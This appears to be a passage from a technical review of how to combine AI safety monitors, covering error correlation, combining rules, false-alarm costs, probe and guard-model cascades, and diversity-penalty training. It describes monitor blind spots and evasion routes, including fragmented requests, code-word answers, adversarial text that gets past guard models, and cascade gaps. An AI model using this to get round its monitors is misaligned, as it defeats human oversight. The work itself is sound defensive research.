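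### How many independent members a set is worth

A standard formula from survey sampling turns an average error correlation into an *effective number* of independent members. Take N members whose errors have the same variance σ² and the same correlation ρ between every pair. (For yes-or-no errors, ρ is the same as φ.) The variance of their average error is

σ²·(1 + (N−1)ρ)/N

With independent errors it would be σ²/N. The effective number is the number of independent members that would give the same variance:

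N_eff = N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

This equals N when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1. For any positive ρ, it cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many members there are.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, applied the formula to copies of the same model. They used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and questions about common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The copies differed only in the randomness with which they produced text, and the average correlation between their errors was about 0.68. Ten copies were therefore worth

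10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) = 10/7.12 ≈ 1.4

independent members. Since 1/0.68 is 1.47, no number of further copies would raise this to 1.5. In simulated prediction markets made up of copies of one of these models, accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% whether there were 5 copies or 40. A single copy working alone reached 70%.

Mixing models helps, but errors of different models in the same study still had a correlation of about 0.40, which would make ten members worth only 2.2 independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got almost the same result from nine judges in seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had labelled. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent.

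The formula assumes equal correlations between all pairs of judges. Kohli checked it without that assumption by dividing the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix, which gave 2.16 instead of 2.18. The labels are a bigger concern. They are majority votes by annotators who sometimes disagreed widely, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

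*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) has the figures closest to safety monitoring. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better. On 400 general pairs, their average accuracy was 92% and their error correlation was 0.56. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60, so three judges from three companies were worth about as much as ten copies of one small model. The 0.60 correlation is also higher than the φ of about 0.43 for the two judges in Yang's tests.

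The table shows these results alongside those from *SynthAVE* (2026), which tested 21 combinations of model and prompt on labelling products for online shops.

| Set | Members | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one small model (Begin and colleagues) | 10 | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on safety pairs (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.60 | 1.4 |
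| Judges from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Six leading and five small open models on safety pairs (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.25 | 3.1 |

The effective number describes the variance of an average, and it doesn't give the joint-miss rate. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of attacks and every pair jointly misses 2%, so φ is 0.11 for each pair and the effective number is about 2.5. The effective number is the same whether all three monitors miss the same 2% of attacks or each pair misses a separate 2%. If an operator stops any input that at least one monitor flags, 2% of attacks get through in the first case and none in the second.

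### Which differences go with different failures

Stronger models share more errors partly because they are good at the same things, but how hard weaker models find the items doesn't seem to explain much of the overlap. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the small open models found each general pair, the correlation between leading models' errors hardly changed. On the same pairs, the correlation between a leading model's errors and a small open model's was only 0.07. Their unequal accuracy would limit it to about 0.5 even if the small model repeated every mistake the leading model made, so 0.07 reflects a real difference in their errors. In attacks on agents, weaker models tend to fail where stronger ones do, but that pattern is mostly absent here.

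The evidence is mixed on whether models from the same family make more correlated errors. *SynthAVE* reports an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Hossain and colleagues tested small open judges and found that those from the same family were more correlated than those from different families on one dataset, but slightly less correlated on another.

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a late stage of training in which a model learns to favour the responses that people or other models prefer. The correlation between copies of the same model was higher after this stage than before it, rising from 0.56 to 0.80 for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 for one with 70 billion. Hossain and colleagues found no such effect when they trained judges with a related reinforcement learning method. The average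 correlation across three models, each given two prompts, fell slightly from 0.17 to 0.15.

The two results may be compatible. Preference optimisation tends to make a model's responses less varied, so copies of that model respond more alike, but it may not make the model more similar to other models. In that case, it would explain why using ten copies helps so little, but not why GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 share so many mistakes.

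Varying the copies at run time helped somewhat. Begin and colleagues lowered the correlation between copies from 0.85 to 0.54 by raising the sampling temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, with little loss of accuracy. At a temperature of 1.5, the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped from about 70% to 62%. Giving each copy a different role, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. Assigning roles had a larger effect than varying the prompts did on the programs in Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, but ten copies were still equivalent to only about two independent members.

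A developer who wants to train models apart needs some measure of difference that predicts different failures. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared two candidates across 38 models. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. One measure was the difference in meaning between two models' responses. The other used a file compressor, on the principle that two texts with common patterns compress better together than separately. If C is compressed length, the distance between texts x and y is

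(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

To remove the effect of which characters a model uses, they also scrambled each response and subtracted the part of the distance that the scrambled versions predicted. They then checked both measures against shared wrong answers on ten sets of test questions unrelated to the original prompts.

Difference in meaning did not predict shared failures when the models' accuracy was held fixed. The compression measure did predict them, with a rank correlation of −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12) after controlling for accuracy and meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten sets but could be distinguished from zero on only four. The most distant fifth of pairs still failed together more often than chance, but had about half as much excess shared failure as the least distant fifth.

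This relationship is weak and observational. Tieman and Markou did not build ensembles from distant models or train any model to be more distant. Before they controlled for character use, greater compression distance was even associated with slightly more shared failure. A penalty that only pushes monitors to word their reasons differently, or to say different things on harmless text, could therefore do so without reducing their joint misses.

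## Choosing the monitors and the rule that combines them

Before training monitors to differ, a developer has to decide how to combine their outputs, because a difference that helps under one rule can hurt under another. Under an *any-flag* rule, the system blocks an input if at least one monitor flags it. Under *majority voting*, more than half of the monitors must flag it. Under *averaging*, the system compares the mean of the monitors' scores, sometimes weighted, with a single threshold.

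### Which differences help under each rule

Results on ordinary questions show that the combining rule matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them and the best single model on 90.5%, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), every set of models included a member that was right on some questions the best member got wrong, but a majority vote among three models beat the best of the three in only about 10% of sets.

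Nobody can achieve the 98.4% in practice, because nobody knows in advance which model will be right. Monitors avoid this problem on harmful inputs, where the right verdict is always to flag. A rule that blocks an input if any monitor flags it therefore stops every attack that at least one monitor recognises. But the rule also blocks a harmless input whenever even one monitor wrongly flags it.

Under majority voting, a lone correct monitor achieves nothing. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) gives an identity that separates helpful disagreement from harmful disagreement. For a single input with two possible verdicts,

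error of the vote = average error of the members − s·D

where D is the share of members that disagree with the majority, and s is +1 if the majority is right and −1 if it is wrong. If one of three monitors misses an attack, the average error is 1/3, D is 1/3 and the vote's error is 0. If two of them miss it, the average error is 2/3, D is still 1/3 and the vote's error is 1. A training penalty that simply increases disagreement could produce either result. To help a majority vote, it has to spread the misses so thinly that most monitors still catch each attack.

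Averaging uses the size of each score, so a monitor that is confidently wrong can outvote one that is right. Suppose two monitors' scores on harmless inputs are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores on a given attack have the same spread around a mean that depends on the attack. If the operator sets the thresholds so that each rule flags 0.1% of harmless inputs, the monitors miss these shares of attacks:

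| Rule | Both mildly suspicious (means 3 and 3) | One alarmed, one blind (5 and 0) | One alarmed, one confidently wrong (5 and −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either monitor flags | 38% | 4% | 4% |
| Average score passes a threshold | 12% | 33% | 95% |
| Both monitors flag | 24% | 97% | 100% |

One monitor alone would miss 54% of the attacks in the first column. Averaging does best there because the random parts of the two scores partly cancel, which allows a lower threshold. The any-flag rule does best when each monitor is a specialist. A developer who plans to average should look for monitors whose scores vary independently and stay near neutral on attacks they can't recognise. With an any-flag rule, a monitor can miss most attacks and still be useful if it reliably catches a few that the others don't.

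A *cascade* runs a monitor that uses little compute on every input and passes only some inputs to a second monitor that uses more. The second monitor can't correct the first one's confident misses because it never receives those inputs. Differences between the monitors therefore help only on inputs that the first one passes on.

### What the rule costs in false alarms

Three monitors that each flag 1% of harmless inputs can produce very different combined rates:

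| How the false alarms overlap | Any monitor flags | At least two flag | All three flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the same inputs | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Each shared by exactly two monitors | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Independent | 2.97% | 0.03% | 0.0001% |
| All on different inputs | 3% | 0% | 0% |

The range from 1% to 3% is why monitors under an any-flag rule should share their false alarms but not their misses. Under majority voting, their false alarms should differ too, because the vote cancels a false alarm that only one monitor raises. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026), six language-model reviewers judged harmless items separately. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.33, and the majority's false-alarm rate was 13 percentage points higher than it would have been with independent errors. The same overlap would have lowered the false-alarm rate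 of an any-flag rule.

Current models don't naturally miss different bad cases while raising false alarms on the same good ones. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models that approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions. For open models from different families, the estimated correlation between two models averaged about 0.58 on good cases, where an error is a false alarm, and 0.60 on bad cases, where an error is a miss. These are correlations between hidden scores assumed to lie behind the votes, and φ for the same votes would be lower. Individual pairs did differ between good and bad cases, so a developer could look for pairs whose false alarms are more correlated than their misses.

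The combined false-alarm rate under an any-flag rule cannot exceed the sum of the individual rates, however correlated the monitors are. An operator who can tolerate 0.1% in total could therefore allow each of three monitors a third of that, but only if the individual rates are known. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) simulated 12 independent warning signals with thresholds that had produced no false alarms in two calibration runs. On new data, the individual signals had false-alarm rates of 4% to 58%, and the any-flag combination had a rate of 98.5%. Setting the thresholds of the whole system on a large sample of fresh harmless traffic is safer and also accounts for any overlap between the monitors' false alarms.

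When monitors share misses, an any-flag system needs more of them to reach the same reliability, and the extra monitors raise more false alarms. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) studied the equivalent problem of releasing a new model only if it passes every test. In one example, eight tests with independent errors were enough to make a clearance meet the target for trustworthiness. With a correlation of 0.5 between the tests' hidden scores, meeting the same target took 5,182 tests, and fewer than one in ten good models passed them all. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured false refusals directly for their stack of seven defences.

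Majority voting avoids that growth in false alarms, but shared errors limit how much it can help. In Li and Hai's simplest model, members with accuracy p and a hidden-score correlation of ρ still have an error rate of

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

when their number is infinite, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each member is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.6, the error rate falls from 20% to about 14% and no further.

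Li and Hai also tested intermediate rules that require a chosen number of votes. They chose the number using half of the items, based on how much loss each kind of error causes, and measured the average loss on the other half. It was 60.25 for majority voting, 52.50 when they chose the number as if errors were independent, and 50.77 when they also modelled the correlations. About four-fifths of the improvement came from adjusting the rule for the losses from each kind of error. The study did not test safety monitors, but its result is a good reason to make this adjustment before working on correlations.

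### Why comparisons need equal false alarms and equal compute

Suppose a monitor misses 10% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless inputs, and an operator adds a second that flags 10% of all inputs at random. Under an any-flag rule, the share of missed attacks falls to 9%, and φ between the two monitors is zero. But the added monitor can't tell harmful inputs from harmless ones, and it raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 10.9%. A set of monitors is better than a single one only if it misses fewer attacks at the same combined false-alarm rate.

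A published benchmark shows how misleading other comparisons can be. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guard models and moderation services on more than 100,000 texts, half of them harmful. They ranked monitors mainly by F1, which combines the share of harmful texts that a monitor flags with the share of its flags that are correct. The one-billion-parameter version of Meta's LlamaGuard 3 had a higher average F1 (0.485) than the eight-billion-parameter version (0.423), and the team concluded that larger models aren't always better. But both versions scored below 0.5, which is what flagging texts by coin toss would score. On messaging-platform texts, the published figures imply that the small version flagged 44% of the harmful texts and about 45% of the harmless ones. The large version flagged 49% and about 12%, so it was a much better monitor.

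Averaging performance over all thresholds can also rank monitors in the wrong order. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compared probes with language models at recognising high-stakes conversations, such as medical ones. The probes did better than a prompted eight-billion-parameter Llama model when performance was averaged over all thresholds, but worse at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%.

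A second monitor takes compute that a developer could instead use for a better first monitor, or for running the first one several times. *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* (2026) found that differently built monitors beat identical copies with the same compute. A larger single model is often harder to beat than identical copies, and choosing diverse monitors over stronger ones can reduce accuracy.

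### A probe and a guard model

The best-documented case of useful difference between production monitors is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026. The company's previous system had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Although they checked different text, the two classifiers shared a blind spot. Attackers could scatter a request in harmless-looking pieces, or get the model to answer in code words that made sense only to someone who had read the input. Neither classifier received enough of the conversation to recognise the harm.

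Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single *exchange classifier*, a guard model that reads the output together with the input. Human red-teamers found 13 high-risk weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old pair and two in 226,000 attempts on the new classifier. Giving each monitor a different part of a conversation makes the monitors different, but some attacks are recognisable only from the whole conversation.

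The team then looked for an additional monitor that needed less compute. It trained a linear probe on activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, the model being protected. The probe's training data was about a quarter of the exchanges used to train the guard models, with graded labels from another guard model instead of yes-or-no labels. The comparison included two guard models, a small one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and an extra-small one about a third of its size. The team tested the monitors on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work it had not used for training. It set every monitor and every pair to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chats.

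On this test, the probe alone let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching the small guard model. To combine two monitors, the team took a weighted average of their *logits*, which are scores before conversion to probabilities:

z = α·z₁ + (1−α)·z₂

The probe and the small guard model together let through fewer attacks than either did alone, and fewer than the small and extra-small guard models together. The probe also adds less compute than the extra-small guard model, which adds about a third to the compute of the small one, so a comparison at equal compute would have favoured the probe even more.

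The likely reason is that the probe made different errors. Its ranking of the attacks by score agreed less with the small guard model's ranking than the extra-small guard model's did. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the probe and the guard model as complementary for this reason. Training on different data was evidently not necessary to make the errors differ. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what the probe reads, because the probe also depends on a different base model and is a linear function, while the guard models are whole language models. A rank correlation over all attacks is also only indirect evidence of how often the monitors miss the same attack, since they catch most of the attacks.

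The test had other weaknesses. The attacks were fixed, so nobody was trying to beat the probe and the guard model together. The team also chose α separately for each pair to minimise successful attacks on the test set, which makes every pair look better than it would on new attacks. This probably matters little for the probe and the small guard model, because equal weights worked almost as well. Although the monitors had equal false alarms on WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the guard models did.

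In the production version, the probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations and the guard model is based on Haiku 4.5. For exchanges that the probe forwards to the guard model, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the guard model's. The guard model never reads the other 94.5% or so of exchanges, so it can't catch attacks that the probe scores as clearly harmless.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk weaknesses found | Per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
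|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two guard models | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and guard model | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and certain, but the gain in robustness over the cascade of guard models is uncertain. If the final system had the same rate of weaknesses as the cascade, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. The two systems also protected different models and had different false alarm rates, with the final system refusing somewhat more traffic than the cascade. Anthropic announced an 87% fall in refusals, but that is relative to the 0.38% reported for the first published version. Relative to the older system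 in the table, refusals fell by about a third.

### Other differences in what monitors read

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind also paired a probe with a language model, and each was better at catching different types of attack. Their preferred probe missed 2.4% of cyberattack requests disguised with known jailbreak techniques, compared with 8.7% for a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the probe missed 42% of requests that another model had rewritten as stories, while Gemini missed 21%. Gemini was also better at catching attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

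The team combined the probe and Gemini in a cascade that uses the probe's verdict when its score is very high or very low and sends the rest to Gemini. The cascade had a lower weighted error than Gemini alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Gemini on everything. But the error bars are wide, so many of the differences between settings could be due to chance. The team also says that its methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

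*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* found a similar pattern. Adding a language model to a probe improved the results even when the language model was weaker than the probe, which suggests that the two made different errors. But no such combination beat the strongest language model's best result. A probe can therefore greatly reduce the compute needed for good monitoring without necessarily improving on the best available monitor.

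Anthropic has since added a monitor that uses the protected model itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, *self-assessment*, in which Claude receives a short instruction after each response and rates the safety of the conversation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the text. At a 1% false-alarm rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had classified as potentially harmful, and it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. The 78% measures agreement with another monitor, so it doesn't show how many different attacks each one catches. Self-assessment may also share some blind spots with the model it protects, because a prompt that gets Claude to help could also lead it to rate the conversation as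 harmless.

### Base models, training data and policy domains

Using different base models is a simple way to avoid near-identical monitors. In Li and Hai's experiment, repeated votes by the same model had a median hidden-score correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three such votes reduced the loss by only 0.001. The correlation between families, about 0.6, is much lower but still high. After adjusting for capability and type of task, Li and Hai could not tell whether two models from the same family shared more misses than two from different families. The measured correlation of each candidate pair is therefore a better basis for choosing monitors than model family.

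Developers also train monitors to recognise different kinds of harm. Kang and colleagues tested monitors on cases drawn from more than 150 safety policies in eight domains. IBM's three-billion-parameter Granite Guardian had the highest F1 in finance, law and education, while LLM Guard, which runs on GPT-4o, was best on social media and MDJudge 2 was best on cybersecurity. LlamaGuard 4 caught 76% of harmful cybersecurity texts but only 3% of texts that broke European data-protection rules. Kang and colleagues suggest that the models' training explains such differences, though they didn't test this.

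An any-flag rule accumulates false alarms from every specialist. The published figures imply that the small Granite Guardian caught 86% of harmful finance texts while flagging about 4% of harmless ones. On messaging platforms it caught 82% of harmful texts but flagged nearly half of the harmless ones. An operator could keep it for finance by sending each text to the specialist for its domain, but then most texts would get only one check. If the monitors produce usable scores, setting a separate threshold for each domain would let several monitors keep checking each text. A domain monitor can also make finer distinctions than a general one. For example, Anthropic trains Claude Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish four categories of cybersecurity use, from clearly dangerous to clearly benign.

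The monitor that does best on ordinary harmful texts in a domain may not do best under attack. Kang and colleagues took harmful texts that five leading monitors all flagged and added text optimised to mislead monitors. In human resources, the five-billion-parameter version of Granite Guardian had the highest F1, but the additions got 99% of these texts past it. They got 35% past WildGuard, a guard model with a lower F1 in that domain. An operator who assigned each domain to the monitor with the highest F1 would have chosen Granite Guardian, which was easier to attack. The domain averages also don't show how often monitors miss the same texts.

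### Defences that change the same model

Combining safeguards that change the protected model or its prompt is different from combining separate monitors. In *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 28 individual and combined defences on LLaVA-1.5, a model that accepts images and text. Safety reminders and safety training mostly made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often, while rewriting or analysing the request mostly helped it tell the two apart.

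These are some of the results for the version with 13 billion parameters, on a dataset whose harmless requests can look harmful:

| Defence | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 4% |
| Safety reminder | 47% | 8% |
| Safety training | 49% | 12% |
| Reminder and safety training | 74% | 38% |
| Analysis of the user's intention | 26% | 3% |
| Intention analysis and reminder | 49% | 10% |

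Long and colleagues conclude that defences with the same effect reinforce each other, while mixing the two kinds gives a better balance. The results support the first conclusion more clearly than the second. Here, adding intention analysis to the reminder made almost no difference. It did help with a smaller version of the model and another dataset, where the model refused 36% of harmful requests with both defences, compared with 7% and 12% with each defence alone, and refused only 3% of harmless requests.

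Under an any-flag rule, two separate monitors with false-alarm rates of 8% and 12% have a combined rate of at most 20%. The reminder and the safety training together reached 38% because both changed how the same model responds. Operators can use the individual rates of separate monitors to calculate limits on their combined rate, but they have to measure the combined rate directly when both changes are made to the same model.

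## Training monitors with a penalty for similar errors

A developer who trains several monitors can try to make them differ, for example with a diversity penalty, rather than relying only on differences among existing monitors. Research on such penalties goes back to the 1990s. Most of it concerns ensembles that average their members' outputs, and the larger recent experiments mostly test image classifiers, so it provides only indirect evidence about monitors used under an any-flag rule.

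### The ambiguity identity

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, used a simple identity to relate an ensemble's error to the disagreement among its members. Let f₁, …, f_M be the outputs of M networks for one input, f̄ their average and t the correct value. Then

(f̄ − t)² = mean of (fᵢ − t)² − mean of (fᵢ − f̄)²

The ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus their spread around the ensemble's output. Krogh and Vedelsby call this spread the *ambiguity*. The identity follows from splitting each member's error, fᵢ − t, into (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − t), squaring it and averaging over the members. The cross term disappears because deviations from an average sum to zero.

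Suppose the correct output for an attack is 1, and two monitors output 0.4 and 0.8. The ensemble outputs 0.6, so its error is 0.4² = 0.16. The monitors' errors are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20. Each output is 0.2 away from 0.6, so the spread is 0.2² = 0.04. The identity gives 0.16 = 0.20 − 0.04.

Because the spread can't be negative, the ensemble's error is never higher than its members' average error. It can be higher than the best member's error, as it is here. The spread doesn't depend on t, so a developer can measure it on unlabelled data. Changing the outputs to increase the spread usually changes the average error too, so more spread isn't always better.

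### Negative correlation learning

Liu and Yao (1999), in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation*, turned disagreement into a training objective. The loss for member i is

eᵢ = ½(fᵢ − t)² + λ·(fᵢ − f̄)·Σ(fⱼ − f̄)

where the sum runs over all the other members and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is negative when member i deviates from the average in the opposite direction to the others combined. Since all the deviations sum to zero, that is always the case unless fᵢ equals f̄, and the term simplifies to −λ(fᵢ − f̄)². The penalty for similar errors is therefore also a reward for being far from the average.

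Training works as follows:

1. Initialise M networks with different random weights.
2. Run all of them on the same batch of examples and average their outputs for each example.
3. For each network and example, compute the error signal δᵢ = (fᵢ − t) − λ(fᵢ − f̄).
4. Backpropagate each signal through its own network and update that network's weights.
5. Repeat until training ends, then use the average output as the ensemble's prediction.

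The formula in step 3 treats f̄ and the other members' deviations as constants. A later version of the method also differentiates through the average, but this gives the same training signal once λ is rescaled by a factor of 1 − 1/M.

For the outputs 0.4 and 0.8 with target 1, the signals are:

| λ | Signal for the output 0.4 | Signal for the output 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
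| 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

A negative signal raises the output. At λ = 0 each network trains independently on its own error. At λ = 1 both networks train on the ensemble's error of −0.4, however good or bad they are individually. For values in between, the training rule minimises a mixture of the two objectives:

(1 − λ) × average member error + λ × ensemble error

*Regularized negative correlation learning for neural network ensembles* points out that setting λ = 1 amounts to training the whole ensemble as one large network without regularisation, which explains why the method tends to fit noise in the training data.

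At the values of λ that people normally use, the penalty mainly slows the members' convergence toward one another. Subtracting the ensemble's error from δᵢ leaves (1 − λ)(fᵢ − f̄), the part of the signal that changes a member's deviation from the average. If the outputs could move freely, the deviations would shrink whenever λ is below 1, but more slowly than in independent training. They would stay constant at λ = 1 and grow without limit above 1.

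This differs from the limit usually given in the literature, M/(M − 1), or 2 for a pair. That limit keeps one member's loss convex while the others are held fixed. *Self-Error Adjustment* (Zou, 2025) derives a tighter limit, (2M − 1)/(2(M − 1)), or 1.5 for a pair, by also requiring that training reduce the ensemble's error. When all members train at once, any value above 1 is unstable.

### Extending the method to safe and harmful labels

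Monitors usually output a probability q that a text is harmful, and developers train them with cross-entropy. This loss is −ln q for a harmful text and −ln(1 − q) for a harmless one. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* shows that an identity like Krogh and Vedelsby's holds for cross-entropy if the ensemble averages the members' logits instead of their probabilities:

ensemble cross-entropy = average member cross-entropy − mean of KL(q̄ ‖ qᵢ)

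Here q̄ is the probability that corresponds to the average logit, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

With probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8, q̄ is about 0.62. If the text is harmful, the identity gives 0.478 = 0.570 − 0.092. If it is harmless, the ensemble's loss and the average member loss are both higher, but the diversity term is the same: 0.968 = 1.060 − 0.092. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 0.6, and the ensemble's loss is then lower than the average member loss by 0.059 for a harmful text and 0.144 for a harmless one. Both ways of averaging are common, but a developer can compute the diversity term without knowing the label only when averaging logits. Majority voting has no label-free version of the term.

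With averaged logits, the training signal has the same form as before. For monitor i's logit, it is (qᵢ − y) − λ(qᵢ − q̄), where the label y is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless.

The same theory extends the identity from one set of trained models to all the sets that a training procedure might produce:

expected loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity

Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make. Bias measures how wrong a member's typical prediction is across training runs, and variance measures how much its predictions differ between runs. Diversity is the expected spread of the members' predictions. Increasing diversity lowers the loss only if bias and variance stay the same, so according to the theory, it should not simply be maximised.

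For members of the same type, diversity is at most the average variance, and the ensemble has the same bias as its members. If every training run produces a monitor that confidently misses some attack, that shared blind spot comes from bias, and averaging the monitors won't remove it. A penalty might change the bias by changing what each monitor learns, but the decomposition doesn't show that the change would be an improvement. Combining different types of model can reduce the bias directly, because their typical predictions differ. Littlewood and Miller's model of software failures supports mixing methods for much the same reason.

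### Learner collusion

Suppose training moves the two outputs in the first example from 0.4 and 0.8 to −0.1 and 1.3. The average is still 0.6, so the ensemble's error stays at 0.16. But the spread rises from 0.04 to 0.49, and the average member error rises from 0.20 to 0.65. Anyone who tracked only the spread would conclude that the ensemble had become twelve times as diverse, although its prediction hadn't changed.

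*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) calls such offsetting shifts *learner collusion*. Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, but logits have no such limits, so they can move in opposite directions in the same way. Adding 5 to one monitor's logit and subtracting 5 from the other's changes their probabilities from 0.8 and 0.4 to about 0.998 and 0.004, but the averaged logit still corresponds to a probability of 0.62.

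The team varied the training objective from independent training (λ = 0) to *joint training* (λ = 1), which minimises the ensemble's loss directly. It also proved for a wide class of losses that the objective has no minimum when λ exceeds 1, because the spread can grow faster than the members' errors. Joint training might seem the obvious choice, since the ensemble's loss is what the developer cares about. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it did worse with all eight types of network tested. These are five of them:

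| Network | Members | Accuracy, independent training | Accuracy, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 68.1% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 3 | 73.1% | 68.9% |
| DenseNet | 3 | 70.6% | 60.8% |
| SqueezeNet | 5 | 56.3% | 42.7% |
| MobileViT | 3 | 61.3% | 54.7% |

Jeffares and colleagues checked whether collusion was responsible by training ensembles on four regression datasets and looking for three symptoms. The spread stayed low for most values of λ but rose steeply near 1, often to well above the ensemble's own error. Removing each member's constant offset relative to the ensemble, which doesn't change the ensemble's predictions, typically eliminated about half of the spread at λ = 1. Dropping some members at random sharply increased the error of ensembles trained with λ near 1 but hardly changed it for the others. In separate tests on image classification, joint training also produced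 a larger gap between training and test loss.

Constant offsets would make no difference to monitors whose thresholds are set separately. If a monitor's scores all rise by the same amount, an operator who sets its threshold on harmless traffic raises the threshold by that amount, and the monitor flags the same inputs as before. Offsets that vary between inputs do more harm because they add noise to each monitor's scores, and a noisier monitor misses more attacks at a fixed false-alarm rate.

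The effect of removing members matters even more for an any-flag rule, which acts on each monitor's verdict separately and so can't cancel two large opposite errors as averaging can. Jointly trained members performed poorly on their own, so they would be a bad choice for this rule even if their average were accurate.

Jeffares and colleagues note that collusion usually appears only as λ approaches 1, so partial joint training might still be useful. In general, though, they recommend training the members independently.

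### Small and large networks

Negative correlation learning seems to work on small problems. Zou compared several ensemble methods on 15 datasets with 74 to 8,192 examples each, using small networks. Negative correlation learning beat *bagging*, in which each member trains on a random resample of the data, on 13 of the 15. On a collection of 208 sonar signals, it was 86.7% accurate, compared with 79.7% for bagging. On 6,435 examples from satellite images, the two were practically equal. Some of the advantage may come from training each member on more of the data, since a resample leaves out many of the original examples.

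Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested whether such gains carry over to larger networks. They trained 574 ensembles of three or four image classifiers, using four diversity penalties at various strengths. Some versions encouraged disagreement and others discouraged it. Encouraging disagreement improved accuracy in 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it reduced accuracy in 61%, made no significant difference in 29%, and improved accuracy in about 10%.

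On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks was right 71.5% of the time without a penalty. A moderate penalty for similarity reduced this to 71.1% and a strong one to 70.2%. Discouraging disagreement instead left accuracy the same or better in 74% of 149 ensembles of large networks. The overall pattern was similar for other measures of prediction quality and on a test set from a slightly different distribution.

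Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to the large share of a big network's predictions that are already confident and correct. If two monitors both give an attack a probability of 0.99, neither can go much higher, so they can only disagree more if at least one becomes less certain. Lowering one output to 0.79 reduces the average to 0.89 with no benefit. A penalty applied to every input therefore damages correct predictions as well as reducing shared mistakes, and an accurate model makes far more correct predictions than mistakes.

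The team checked this by finding the test images on which the penalty created the most disagreement. An ordinary ensemble classified most of those images correctly. This was also true for small networks, but they make more uncertain or wrong predictions that extra disagreement can improve. Two other results fit the explanation. Large networks that predict unbounded numbers instead of classes could still benefit from a penalty, because one network's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. The penalty also did less harm to classifiers trained to be less confident.

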